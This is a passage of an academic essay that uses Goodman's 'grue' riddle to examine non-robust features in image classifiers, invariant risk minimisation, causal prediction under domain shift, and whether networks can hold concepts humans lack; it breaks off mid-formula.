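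W. V. Quine explained people's preference for "green" over "grue" by their sense of similarity. Two green emeralds look more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if all of them are grue. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says this sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it matches regularities in nature. An animal that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones would leave fewer descendants.

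Unlike entrenchment alone, Quine's answer connects people's sense of similarity to the world, through natural selection. But selection shaped human perception for the things that mattered to human ancestors, which did not include X-rays. It also shaped perception differently in other species. Many animals, and some people, have four kinds of colour-detecting cell instead of the usual three, as Buckner points out, and can see differences that most people miss. Quine's argument is therefore a reason to trust the similarities that people notice, but not a reason to distrust the ones they don't.

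### The twin of a robust feature

Nakkiran objected to the usual definition of a non-robust feature on the ground that every robust feature has a fragile twin. His objection has the same form as Goodman's riddle. Let $S$ be the set of all images that could occur naturally, and let $f$ be a robust feature. One way to build a twin is

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \in S,\\ -f(x) & \text{if } x \notin S.\end{cases}$$

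This construction has the same form as grue, with "in $S$" corresponding to "examined before *t*" and the minus sign to "blue instead of green". Suppose that $f$ is a fur score, positive for cats, and gives a cat photograph 0.8. Someone alters the photograph slightly, and the score falls to 0.7. The twin also gives the original 0.8, but it gives the altered copy $-0.7$.

On natural images the two features have the same values, so they are equally useful. Under attack they come apart. If $f$ keeps an average agreement of at least $\gamma$ with the label, and the opponent can always take an image just outside $S$, then

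$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f'(x+\delta)\Big] \le -\gamma .$$

We can equally well define $f$ from its twin $f'$, by keeping the value inside the set $S$ of natural images and reversing it outside, just as speakers of "grue" can define "green". So we can't reject $f'$ merely because its definition mentions $S$.

In one respect the twin is harder to expose than grue. Anyone can test grue by waiting until *t*, digging up an emerald and looking at it. But $f$ and $f'$ agree on all natural photographs, including future ones, so no ordinary test set, however large, can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an altered photograph and the fact that the animal in front of the camera was still a cat. That fact doesn't depend on human eyesight, so it would be a reason to prefer $f$ even for a species with quite different vision.

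Nakkiran concluded that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous, since it implies that every collection of images has some. Whether a twin matters depends on whether a network would compute it. An exact twin would have to separate natural images perfectly from all others, which is hard, but networks can learn something close. When a network memorised mislabelled black and white images, its output had to change very steeply between neighbouring images, and it then behaved much like a twin.

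### A good feature mixed with a useless one

A twin is a philosopher's construction. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for fragile features that a simple classifier could actually have. He used weighted sums of pixels, with weights $a$, rescaled to have variance 1. If an opponent can move an image by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$, the agreement between such a feature and the label in the worst case is

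$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of the list of weights and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before rescaling. A feature is fragile when its weights are large compared with how much the sum varies from image to image.

Goh broke pictures of trucks and frogs down into basic patterns and found that the fine-grained ones were less robust and less useful. He found no features that were both useful and fragile, so he built some. One method adds up many weak, fragile patterns. If 100 uncorrelated features each have an agreement of 0.05 with the label, their rescaled sum has an agreement of 0.5. This method comes closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

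The other method produces what he calls a containment, a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. As an invented example, suppose one measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and an agreement of 0.5 with the label, while a second has a standard deviation of 0.05 and no connection with the label. A mixture of one tenth of the first and nine tenths of the second, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, has an agreement of 0.46, close to that of the first measurement alone. But an opponent who can move the image by 0.1 reduces the mixture's agreement to about $-0.37$, and the first measurement's only to 0.4.

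The mixture is a useful non-robust feature by the standard definition, even though everything useful in it is robust. If all fragile features were like this, there would be no faint predictive patterns to explain. The classifier would have combined an ordinary feature with a useless sensitivity.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that containments can't explain their deterministic-label experiment. Altering a cat towards "deer" would change almost only the useless part of a containment and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label. The new network should then have failed on ordinary photographs, but it did not. The result shows that containments can't be the full explanation, but not that they are rare. Goh accepts the reply, calls it surprising that the experiment can separate the two cases when the definition can't, and regards finding a definition that can as an open problem.

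### Science without the human starting point

Buckner argues that Quine's philosophy allows for features that people can't perceive. Quine trusted the human sense of similarity because it had worked, but expected science to outgrow it. Mature sciences would "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal", until all that mattered was which features appeared in the best-confirmed and most productive theories. If networks can find features that allow more prediction and control, Buckner thinks a follower of Quine should welcome them as a different starting point for science.

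This argument against the human standard works. If the only reason to favour familiar features is that they have worked, then unfamiliar features that work better deserve the same trust. But unfamiliar features often do not work better. Examples are the fragile features that hurt networks on degraded tissue slides and the side markers in the Covid X-rays. A pragmatist would reject those features without asking whether a radiologist can see them.

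In the passage on natural selection, Quine describes a move from an animal's immediate sense of similarity to one determined by scientific hypotheses. Chemists, for example, group substances by molecular structure, whether or not the substances look alike. A trained network's measure of which images are alike comes from training and not from a theory, so it resembles the animal's sense more than the chemist's. Buckner's phrase "different starting point" seems right, as long as "starting" is taken to mean that further steps are needed. The retinal study, in which researchers turned a network's sensitivity into differences that people could measure, shows what those steps can look like.

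Buckner raises a different difficulty. If people can never grasp a feature, even with training or special headsets, explanations that use it are unlikely to produce the feeling of understanding that many philosophers regard as the goal of science. This affects what people get out of a prediction, but it gives no reason to think that the feature will fail on the next case. Buckner suggests sorting non-robust features into types and studying the properties of each.

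### Simplicity and shape

Other philosophers have looked for a rule that separates "green" from "grue" without mentioning human history. Simplicity is the traditional candidate, but a theory's simplicity seems to depend on the language used to state it. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) shows how serious this problem is. If we invent a symbol $\Xi$ that stands for everything a theory asserts, we can write any theory, however absurd, as one short assumption, $\Xi = 0$.

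Scorzato's way out is to ask what scientists can measure. A single direct measurement gives a value and an unbroken range of error, such as 20 ± 1 degrees. Nobody reads a thermometer once and reports "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Now suppose that someone first examines a green emerald at almost exactly time *t*, and the clock is slightly uncertain. The colour measurement is still one unbroken range around green. Translated into the other vocabulary, the result is "either grue or bleen", with a gap in between. (Mathematicians call a region convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a range with a gap is not convex.)

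Could someone build a device that measures grue directly? A colour sensor wired to a clock still produces the split result. Its maker could hide the split by reporting a wider range, which loses accuracy, or a narrower one, which claims too much. The only other option is to postulate some new measurable quantity, which makes the theory longer. Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory $\mathcal{M}$ as

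$$\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{M}) = \min_{\mathcal{M}' \equiv \mathcal{M}} \text{length}\,[P(\mathcal{M}')],$$

where $P(\mathcal{M}')$ is the list of assumptions, including which quantities are directly measurable. The minimum runs over all versions $\mathcal{M}'$ that are logically equivalent and also predict the same measurements with the same precision. The second requirement blocks the $\Xi$ trick, because in general no one can measure $\Xi$ directly with an unbroken range of error.

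Scorzato's account refers to instruments instead of eyes, so a pattern visible only to an ultraviolet camera raises no special problem. It helps less with photographs, because a fur score and a faint pattern of pixels are both calculated from the same measured pixels, and the account can distinguish them only by the length of the calculation. The fur score may well take the longer calculation, so simplicity could favour the pixel pattern. Scorzato also does not try to show that simpler theories are more likely to succeed. The test of the account is whether it reproduces the choices on which scientists broadly agree, so human judgement is still the standard for the measure, even if it is not part of it.

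The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors applies convexity to concepts. He represents a thing as a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities. For colours these are hue, saturation and brightness, and similar colours lie close together. A natural property is a convex region of such a space. Green meets this condition, but grue does not once time is added as a dimension, because its region jumps from green to blue at *t*. Convexity is necessary but not sufficient in this theory, since "not black" also picks out a convex region and hardly seems a natural property.

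Scholz objects that the theory describes how minds arrange things but does not explain why concepts that are tidy in the mind should work in the world. Scholz argues that to explain this, the theory must also claim that nature has its own groupings and that the tidy concepts match them. Otherwise it can only appeal to the success of past predictions, as Hume and Goodman already could.

Neural networks make the objection sharper. A typical image classifier computes a list of numbers $h$ in its last internal layer, and gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The class with the highest score wins, so the region belonging to class $k$ is

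$$R_k = \{\,h : w_k \cdot h + b_k \ge w_j \cdot h + b_j \ \text{ for all } j\,\}.$$

Each inequality divides the space in two along a flat boundary, and the overlap of several such halves is always convex. Every category of every such network is therefore convex in the network's own space, including the "gibbon" region into which the altered panda falls. Convexity can't separate good categories from bad ones unless we specify whose space to use, and choosing the human one reintroduces the human standard.

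### Emeralds nobody examined

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that every consistent predicate is projectible, and that Goodman's puzzle comes from ignoring a condition on the evidence. Someone who has only seen cooked lobsters shouldn't infer that lobsters in the sea are red, because the cooked ones would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. The predicate "red" is fine, but the sample is a poor guide to other lobsters. As Thorn and Schurz state the condition, each thing in the sample that has the property would still have had it outside the sample. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue.

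This condition works well for the medical cases. A Covid patient's X-ray would probably not have shown the same style of side marker if it had come from another collection, since the marker belonged to the source. A man's retinal vessels would presumably still have had more branching points even if he had not taken part in the study. Neither judgment depends on whether anyone can see the feature.

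The condition has two weaknesses. First, Scorzato points out that Goodman treated claims about what would have happened as another form of the same riddle, because deciding them means choosing which regularities to rely on. A committed grue-speaker might insist that an emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. Second, Thorn and Schurz show that the condition lets some bad predicates through. The predicate made of a string of exact descriptions followed by "or blue" passes, because each emerald would have had its exact weight whether or not anyone examined it. The closest equivalent in machine learning is a network that has memorised its training images one by one.

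Thorn and Schurz turn the condition into a result about sampling. They assume that the sample is random and that choosing it changes nothing about the objects themselves except that they are now in the sample. In simulations, they drew 100 objects from 10,000 and compared the share of the sample that had some property with the share of all 10,000 that had it. The average error was never more than about 4 percentage points, however common the property was. Then they tried a property like grue, which an object has if it is in the sample and has the first property, or is outside the sample and lacks it. When every object had the first property, the error was 99 percentage points.

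The first property in these simulations was an arbitrary set of objects with nothing in common. Thorn and Schurz conclude that people may project even highly gerrymandered properties, as long as whether an object has the property doesn't depend on whether it was sampled. This is a direct objection to the human standard, because a strange pattern of pixels can meet this condition as well as fur can.

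They do find an advantage for natural categories when data are scarce. In another simulation they placed a million objects in a space with four qualities, clustered around eight prototypes. One set of categories followed the clusters in the sample, and the other cut the space into eight equal slices along one quality. With small samples, the shares of objects in the clustered categories were closer to the true ones. The gap was small, and it faded as the samples grew. (The slices were convex too, so the simulation favours clusters over mere tidiness of shape. It also assumes a world in which things come in clusters.)

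This suggests why networks might benefit from features that a person would be unwise to rely on. The best retinal network learned from hundreds of thousands of patients, while the people in the retinal lesson saw a few dozen pairs. But the result applies only to new cases from the domain that was sampled. The Covid X-rays were not a random sample of patients, and no number of them would have made the side markers reliable at another hospital.

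### Where a network's preferences come from

Thorn and Schurz discuss an example that closely resembles training a classifier. A device takes a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. Its outputs on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs fit a rule $f$, but they also fit a rule $f^*$ that agrees with $f$ on those inputs and disagrees on all others. Thorn and Schurz hold that the observations alone justify neither rule, and that choosing $f$ requires justified expectations about what such devices are likely to compute.

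A theorem from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning shows how much depends on those expectations. If the true rule belongs to a list $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates, then

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

random examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that any candidate fitting all of them errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new cases from the same source. With 1,000 candidates, and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.01, about 1,150 examples suffice. If the list contains every possible rule for the device, the formula gives about 69 million, far more than the number of inputs. Learning from a modest sample requires ruling most patterns out in advance.

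A large network can still fit them, since it can memorise arbitrary labels. But training reaches some rules much more easily than others, and this preference, the network's learning bias, takes the place of the list. One could call it the network's own entrenchment, because engineers kept designs that had done well before, much as speakers kept "green". Some of what they kept is accidental. Networks trained without labels favour different fragile patterns from networks trained with them, and AlphaZero's choice between two chess openings depended on its random starting weights.

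Other parts of the bias match something outside the network. A convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels, which helps because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show parts of the same object. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the images would contain just as much information about their labels, but the design would lose much of its advantage. Its success on ordinary photographs is therefore evidence about how photographs are structured. The step size that causes checkerboard patterns in generated images does not match anything outside the network.

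Data support a bias in this way only if it could have gone wrong on them. High accuracy on ordinary test images supports a network's bias against the many rules that would have failed on those images, but it does not support $f$ over its twin, since both would have scored the same. Human vision likewise evolved on natural scenes, not on photographs altered pixel by pixel. Neither test accuracy nor evolutionary history settles what to expect from an altered photograph, so researchers have to alter some and check the answers against what was in front of the camera.

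## Causal invariance as a test that does not mention people

Comparing photographs from several sources can sometimes show whether a classifier's rule will hold elsewhere, which photographs from a single source can't do. In the standard example, most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show sand, so a network can score well by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". It then fails on a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose checking how each pattern behaves from one source to the next. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another do. Pasture predicts "cow" in both countries, but the strength of the link depends on the place, so it may weaken or vanish in a third. A cow's shape should predict the label equally well everywhere.

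Researchers call each source of data an environment, and call a feature invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Nothing in this definition refers to human eyesight or vocabulary. A faint pattern of pixels would count as invariant if it predicted "cow" equally well in images from every country.

Datasets often lose the information the test needs. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets had a similar mix. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this hides which patterns vary between groups of writers.

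### Why causes should be stable

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from an older idea about causes. Suppose that temperature and light are the only direct causes of a tomato plant's growth. Moving plants into a greenhouse changes their temperature, but a plant at 25 degrees in the greenhouse should grow as fast as a plant at 25 degrees outdoors with the same light. In general, the distribution of a quantity $Y$, given all its direct causes, stays the same when somebody interferes with other variables, as long as nobody interferes with $Y$ itself. For linear relations, Peters and colleagues write

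$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*},$$

where $e$ is the environment and $S^*$ is the set of variables with non-zero coefficients in $\gamma^*$. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same in every environment.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this in reverse. Researchers try every set of variables, discard the sets whose coefficients or leftover errors differ between environments, and report the variables that appear in all the remaining sets. The set of true causes is very probably among them, so a reported variable is very probably a cause.

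In gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they had not. The difference was no longer significant after allowing for the activity of the gene YPL273W, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause. If the environments are too similar, many sets of variables pass the test, and they may have no variable in common, in which case the method identifies no causes.

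### A coefficient that moves and one that doesn't

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the difference between a cause and an effect with three quantities. In an environment with variance $s$,

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is always 1. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is their covariance divided by the variance of $X_2$, which is $2s/(2s+1)$.

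| Predicting $Y$ from | $s = 20$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.09 |

The invariant rule is much less accurate in familiar environments. At $s = 10$, its average squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the best rule that uses both variables. But if the same two-variable rule is used where $s = 0.1$, its error is 0.83, while the invariant rule's is 0.1. The gap can grow without limit if something interferes with $X_2$ directly. If a broken sensor always reported $X_2$ as a million, the two-variable rule would be wrong by about 909,000, and the invariant rule would be unaffected.

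Strict invariant causal prediction would reject even $X_1$ here, because the noise in $Y$ changes with $s$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best prediction stays the same. They also want a method for photographs, where nobody has a list of variables to try. In their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a network computes a representation $\Phi$ of the input, and a simple classifier $w$ turns the representation into an answer:

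$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

$R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The condition says that one classifier must be the best possible in all the training environments at once. That is hard to compute, so in practice they replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

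The penalty is zero if multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in any environment.

In the worked example, a rule that predicts $aX_1 + bX_2$ has zero penalty in an environment only if

$$s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0 .$$

This can hold at two different values of $s$ only if $b$ is 0 and $a$ is 0 or 1. If both are 0, the rule always outputs 0, and the error term eliminates it. That leaves $a = 1$, so two environments are enough to find the cause.

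Arjovsky and colleagues then tried IRM on images. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit would be right 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with IRM got 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given the images in grey got 73.0% in the test.

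### Rules that pass by accident

Two environments were enough in the worked example because only one variable was misleading. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data that are a linear mixture of invariant features and features that vary with the environment. It proves that IRM reliably finds the invariant rule only if there are more training environments than varying features.

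In an invented example with two background features and two environments, photographs of cows and camels are scored for greenness and cloud cover, each with a standard deviation of 1. In one country, the average greenness is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the average cloud cover is 2 and −2. In another country, the averages are 2 and −2 for greenness and 1 and −1 for cloud cover. Each score has a different relation to the label in the two countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, so it passes the test. In a third country, where cows live on sand under clear skies, both scores might average −1 for cows. The sum would then average −2, and a classifier using it would label cows as camels. Real photographs have far more than two background features, and researchers seldom have more than a handful of environments.

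The problem is worse when networks learn nonlinear rules. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a classifier that uses only invariant features on inputs like the training data and every available feature on all other inputs. It satisfies the practical version of IRM almost perfectly, yet it is wrong nearly every time if the misleading correlations reverse in a new environment. Like "grue", its rule changes outside the cases anyone has examined. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it.

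Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a simpler failure in a simplified version of the coloured digits. Each input has a shape and a colour. The shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the new environment. The table gives half the average squared error, with labels $+1$ and $-1$.

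| Rule | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training because its penalty detects only errors that could be reduced by multiplying every output by the same number. When shape says $+1$ and colour says $-1$, the best output is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. The practical version learns a rule that outputs 0.29, which is too low for both. When shape and colour agree, the rule outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high for both. Scaling up the outputs would reduce the first error but increase the second, and these effects cancel out, so the penalty detects neither. Kamath and colleagues proved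 that adding more training environments of this kind, even infinitely many, need not help.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

These methods have done poorly in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods, including IRM, on seven collections of images that each covered several environments. The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 networks, partly because they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. Ordinary training, done carefully with large networks and varied copies of the training images, matched or beat the best published results. On five of these collections, ordinary training averaged 63.3% accuracy and IRM 61.6%, according to *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*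 (2022).

IRM's success with the coloured digits has not held up well either. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.5% accuracy for IRM and 21.1% for ordinary training when the colours reverse, although its own method reached 59.9%. IRM's original result was 66.9%, and the difference is probably due to the choice of settings such as $\lambda$. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training environments, so choosing the setting with the best accuracy on images like the training images tends to favour one that lets the network use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that choosing settings always takes an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones, so someone using IRM still has to make that assumption.

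### Causes against everything else

The trouble might lie in the algorithms rather than the idea that causes predict better in new places. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea directly on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment or death in hospital. They used published research to sort the columns by their causal relationship to the outcome. For diabetes, past smoking and education count as clear causes, while high blood pressure and heart disease are effects. Obesity is only a possible cause, since diabetes treatment can also make people gain weight. Nastl and Hardt trained models on the clear causes, on the clear and possible causes, and on every column.

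Models that used every column were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new environments. In seven tasks, models that used only clear causes did little more than always give the most common answer, which is very stable but nearly useless. For hospital deaths, where only five of 7,491 columns counted as clear causes, this is why the causal models lost less accuracy than the others in the new environment. In the five tasks that included effects of the target, adding those effects to the causes always improved accuracy in new environments.

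Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the columns labelled as causes were often unstable. In the task about income, place of birth and race had large shifts between environments, while many columns that nobody had called causes hardly shifted at all. Either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors were interfering. They also ran a simulation in which

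$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

with $x$ as the cause and $\mathbf{r}$ as a list of non-causal features. After training with $s = 1$, a model that used everything won when $s$ stayed at 1, and a model that used only $x$ won when $s$ changed to $-1$. Read as a recipe for producing $y$, though, the formula makes $\mathbf{r}$ a cause too, one whose influence happens to change. The simulation is therefore good evidence that stability matters and says little about causation.

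Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark tests causal methods properly only if the misleading correlations reverse, or weaken enough, in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt accept that causal features predict better under strong enough shifts, but argue that such shifts seem rare in the kind of data they studied.

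Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, blame hidden factors that differ between environments and affect both the features and the target. Suppose poverty makes an illness more likely, but nobody has recorded poverty. Owning a car does not prevent the illness, but it gives information about poverty, so including it can make the remaining relations more stable. Reddy and colleagues tested models in new environments using Nastl and Hardt's three lists of features. Boosted decision trees were 69.9% accurate when trained on clear causes, 76.7% with possible causes added, and 77.0% with all features. IRM scored 61.2%, 63.0% and 64.9% on the same lists.

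Causal features predict better when researchers can find them by experiment. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a language model's internal features to predict whether it will answer correctly. Researchers can change these features and see whether the answer changes, so they don't have to rely on expert opinion about what causes what. Many features predicted correctness on familiar kinds of input, but only the few that affected the answer still did on new kinds. A method built on those few did best in eight of ten tests on new kinds of input.

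### Symptoms

A doctor who used only the causes of a disease would have to ignore its symptoms. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that if the label produces the feature, the correlation between them is not spurious. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) warns that a diagnostic model restricted to causal structure can lose highly informative biomarkers. It proposes a penalty that grows with the gap between a feature's statistical contribution and its estimated causal contribution, so that such a biomarker can lose influence without being removed.

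The worked example shows why effects of $Y$ fail the test even when they are excellent evidence about $Y$. $X_2$ acts as a measurement of $Y$ with an error of variance 1 in every environment. Its coefficient changes only because $Y$ varies more in some environments than in others.

Medical tests have the same property. Suppose a test detects 90% of pneumonia cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of people without pneumonia. At the pneumonia rates in the X-ray study (34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH), a positive result would be right about 90% of the time at Mount Sinai and about 18% of the time at the NIH. The relation that IRM examines, from the feature to the label, is therefore unstable. But a positive result multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 18 in both places, so a doctor who knows the local rate can work out the probability that a patient has it.

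A sensible criterion should accept a feature if its relation to the label is stable in either direction, whether predicting the label from the feature or the feature from the label. The metal token in the corner of the X-ray still fails, because the share of pneumonia patients whose X-rays show it also depends on the hospital.

Symptoms can also change between populations, and Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask how many cases researchers need to find out whether they do. In their example, skin cancer has two causes and two symptoms. One symptom differs between populations with different skin tones, and nobody knows whether the other does. Researchers can train one rule on the causes and another that adds the doubtful symptom, then compare them on a few labelled patients from the new population.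 If the errors of the two rules differ by $\Delta$, they need on the order of $1/\Delta$ patients, so a difference of 0.01 takes roughly a hundred. With far fewer, no procedure can reliably pick the better rule. Causal knowledge reduces the number of rules worth comparing, but researchers still need the labelled patients to choose among them.

### Who chooses the environments, and who writes the labels

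Researchers must decide what to compare, and a bad choice can make the test worthless. If they split a dataset in half at random, both halves follow the same distribution, so every real pattern looks invariant. If they split it by one of the effects, a true cause can fail the test. In the worked example, suppose they sort the cases by whether $X_2$ is positive. $Y$ tends to be higher than $X_1$ in the positive group and lower in the other, so even the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ seems to shift. Some methods divide the data into environments automatically, as Ye and colleagues' survey describes, but then the method's designer has made the choice.

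Stability across the chosen environments is also not enough, since a classifier that ignores its input is perfectly stable. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) argue that a feature can be invariant without being causally effective, so researchers should measure whether it is necessary and sufficient for the right answer.

The labels raise a harder problem. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented conversation between two students, one of whom points out that people label most photographs by looking at them. The pixels then cause the label, through a person's judgement. If so, the causes of the label "cow" are whatever features the labellers respond to, and a rule that admits only causes admits only the features people use.

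The other student replies that some labels don't come from the image. A biopsy, for example, might supply the label for an X-ray of a tumour. The tumour then causes both the label and the shadow on the film, and nothing in the image causes the label. A rule that allowed only causes of the label would exclude the whole image. Invariance is a more useful test than causation here, because the shadow can pass it if tumours cast similar shadows at every hospital.

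A real cause can also have a much weaker effect in one place than in another. Nastl and Hardt cite studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. They also cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people suppose.

### Does an attacker count as an environment?

Suppose a faint texture predicts "cat" equally well in photographs from every country and every camera. It passes the invariance test, although an attacker could reverse it in any single picture by changing each pixel imperceptibly. One reply is that the attacker creates another environment, and that tiny alterations are a change in the data like fog or a new scanner, except that somebody has picked the worst case.

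This view is useful for distinguishing resistance to tiny alterations from resistance to change in general. In the medical experiments, for example, robust training did not give the best score on degraded pneumonia X-rays.

The attacker's changes would count as a new environment under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition. It allows any intervention that leaves the average relation between the label and its direct causes intact, keeps the noise in the label within a finite range and doesn't create a causal loop. If the label records which animal stood in front of the camera, changing the pixels afterwards meets all three conditions. Replacing the entire picture with a picture of a dog also meets them, and no feature of the image survives that. The theory of causation doesn't limit what the attacker may do, so somebody has to set that limit.

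Unlike countries and cameras, attackers also study the classifier and pick the alteration that harms it most. Each new classifier therefore faces a new environment, which researchers can't sample beforehand for the test. KataGo's developer had this problem when he trained the program on ring positions and attackers found new rings.

The list of environments should include an attacker for a spam filter, but not for a program that sorts a museum's old photographs, because nobody has a motive to fool that program.

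## Whether a model can know something through concepts people lack

A feature can predict reliably in every setting people care about and still match no concept people have. A network that relies on such a feature may have good grounds for its answers, but people may be unable to say what the network knows if they have no words for those grounds.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* includes a chess position in which most players with White would capture with a rook and keep playing on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, and according to the paper no other plan keeps White's advantage. Suppose, going beyond what the paper shows, that AlphaZero rates the position as winning for White based on one feature of its internal activity, K. Suppose also that no chess book has a word for K, and that grandmasters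 can't say what positions with a high K score have in common.

Three different claims might be among the things the network knows:

| Claim | Can people express it? |
|---|---|
| White can force a win | Yes, already |
| The position has K, and people could learn K | Only after somebody teaches them K |
| The position has K, and K is beyond human minds | Never |

The claim that White can force a win is an ordinary human claim, and only the network's way of reaching it is strange, much as a blood test and a doctor's examination can lead to the same diagnosis. The claims about K are harder because K is part of their content. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* defines a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that one learner can pass to another and that helps with a task. For example, someone who learns what a beak is can use it to recognise birds. K could meet this definition without any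 person having it, since the learner could be another network.

### What a proposition is

Philosophers call what a person believes or knows a "proposition". "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two views of what propositions are. On one view, they are structures built from concepts, so the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large contains the concepts of the bridge and of being large. On the other view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or ways the world could be, in which it is true.

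Buckner points out that some animals and people have a fourth kind of colour-detecting cell, which helps show how the two views differ. A bird's plumage can look plain to most people and vivid to a possible mate. Suppose one patch of feathers excites the four kinds of cell by 5, 3, 2 and 7 units, and another excites them by 5, 3, 2 and 1. An observer with only the first three kinds gets the same readings from both patches and sees no difference. An observer with all four sees two colours, and might invent a name for the colour of the first patch.

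The three-cell observer can still measure the reflected light with an instrument and work out that the first patch would excite a fourth kind of cell more. If propositions are ways the world could be, this observer knows the same thing as the four-cell observer, since the two claims are true in the same circumstances. If propositions are built from concepts, the observers know different things, because one claim contains a concept that comes from seeing the colour and the other contains a concept from optics. On this view, the three-cell observer can tell when the other is right but can't have the same thought.

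K works similarly. A network is a long piece of arithmetic, so anyone with a copy of it can write down exactly which positions have K. If $z(x)$ is the layer's activity at position $x$ and $v$ is the feature's list of weights, then $x$ has K when

$$v^\top z(x) \ge c$$

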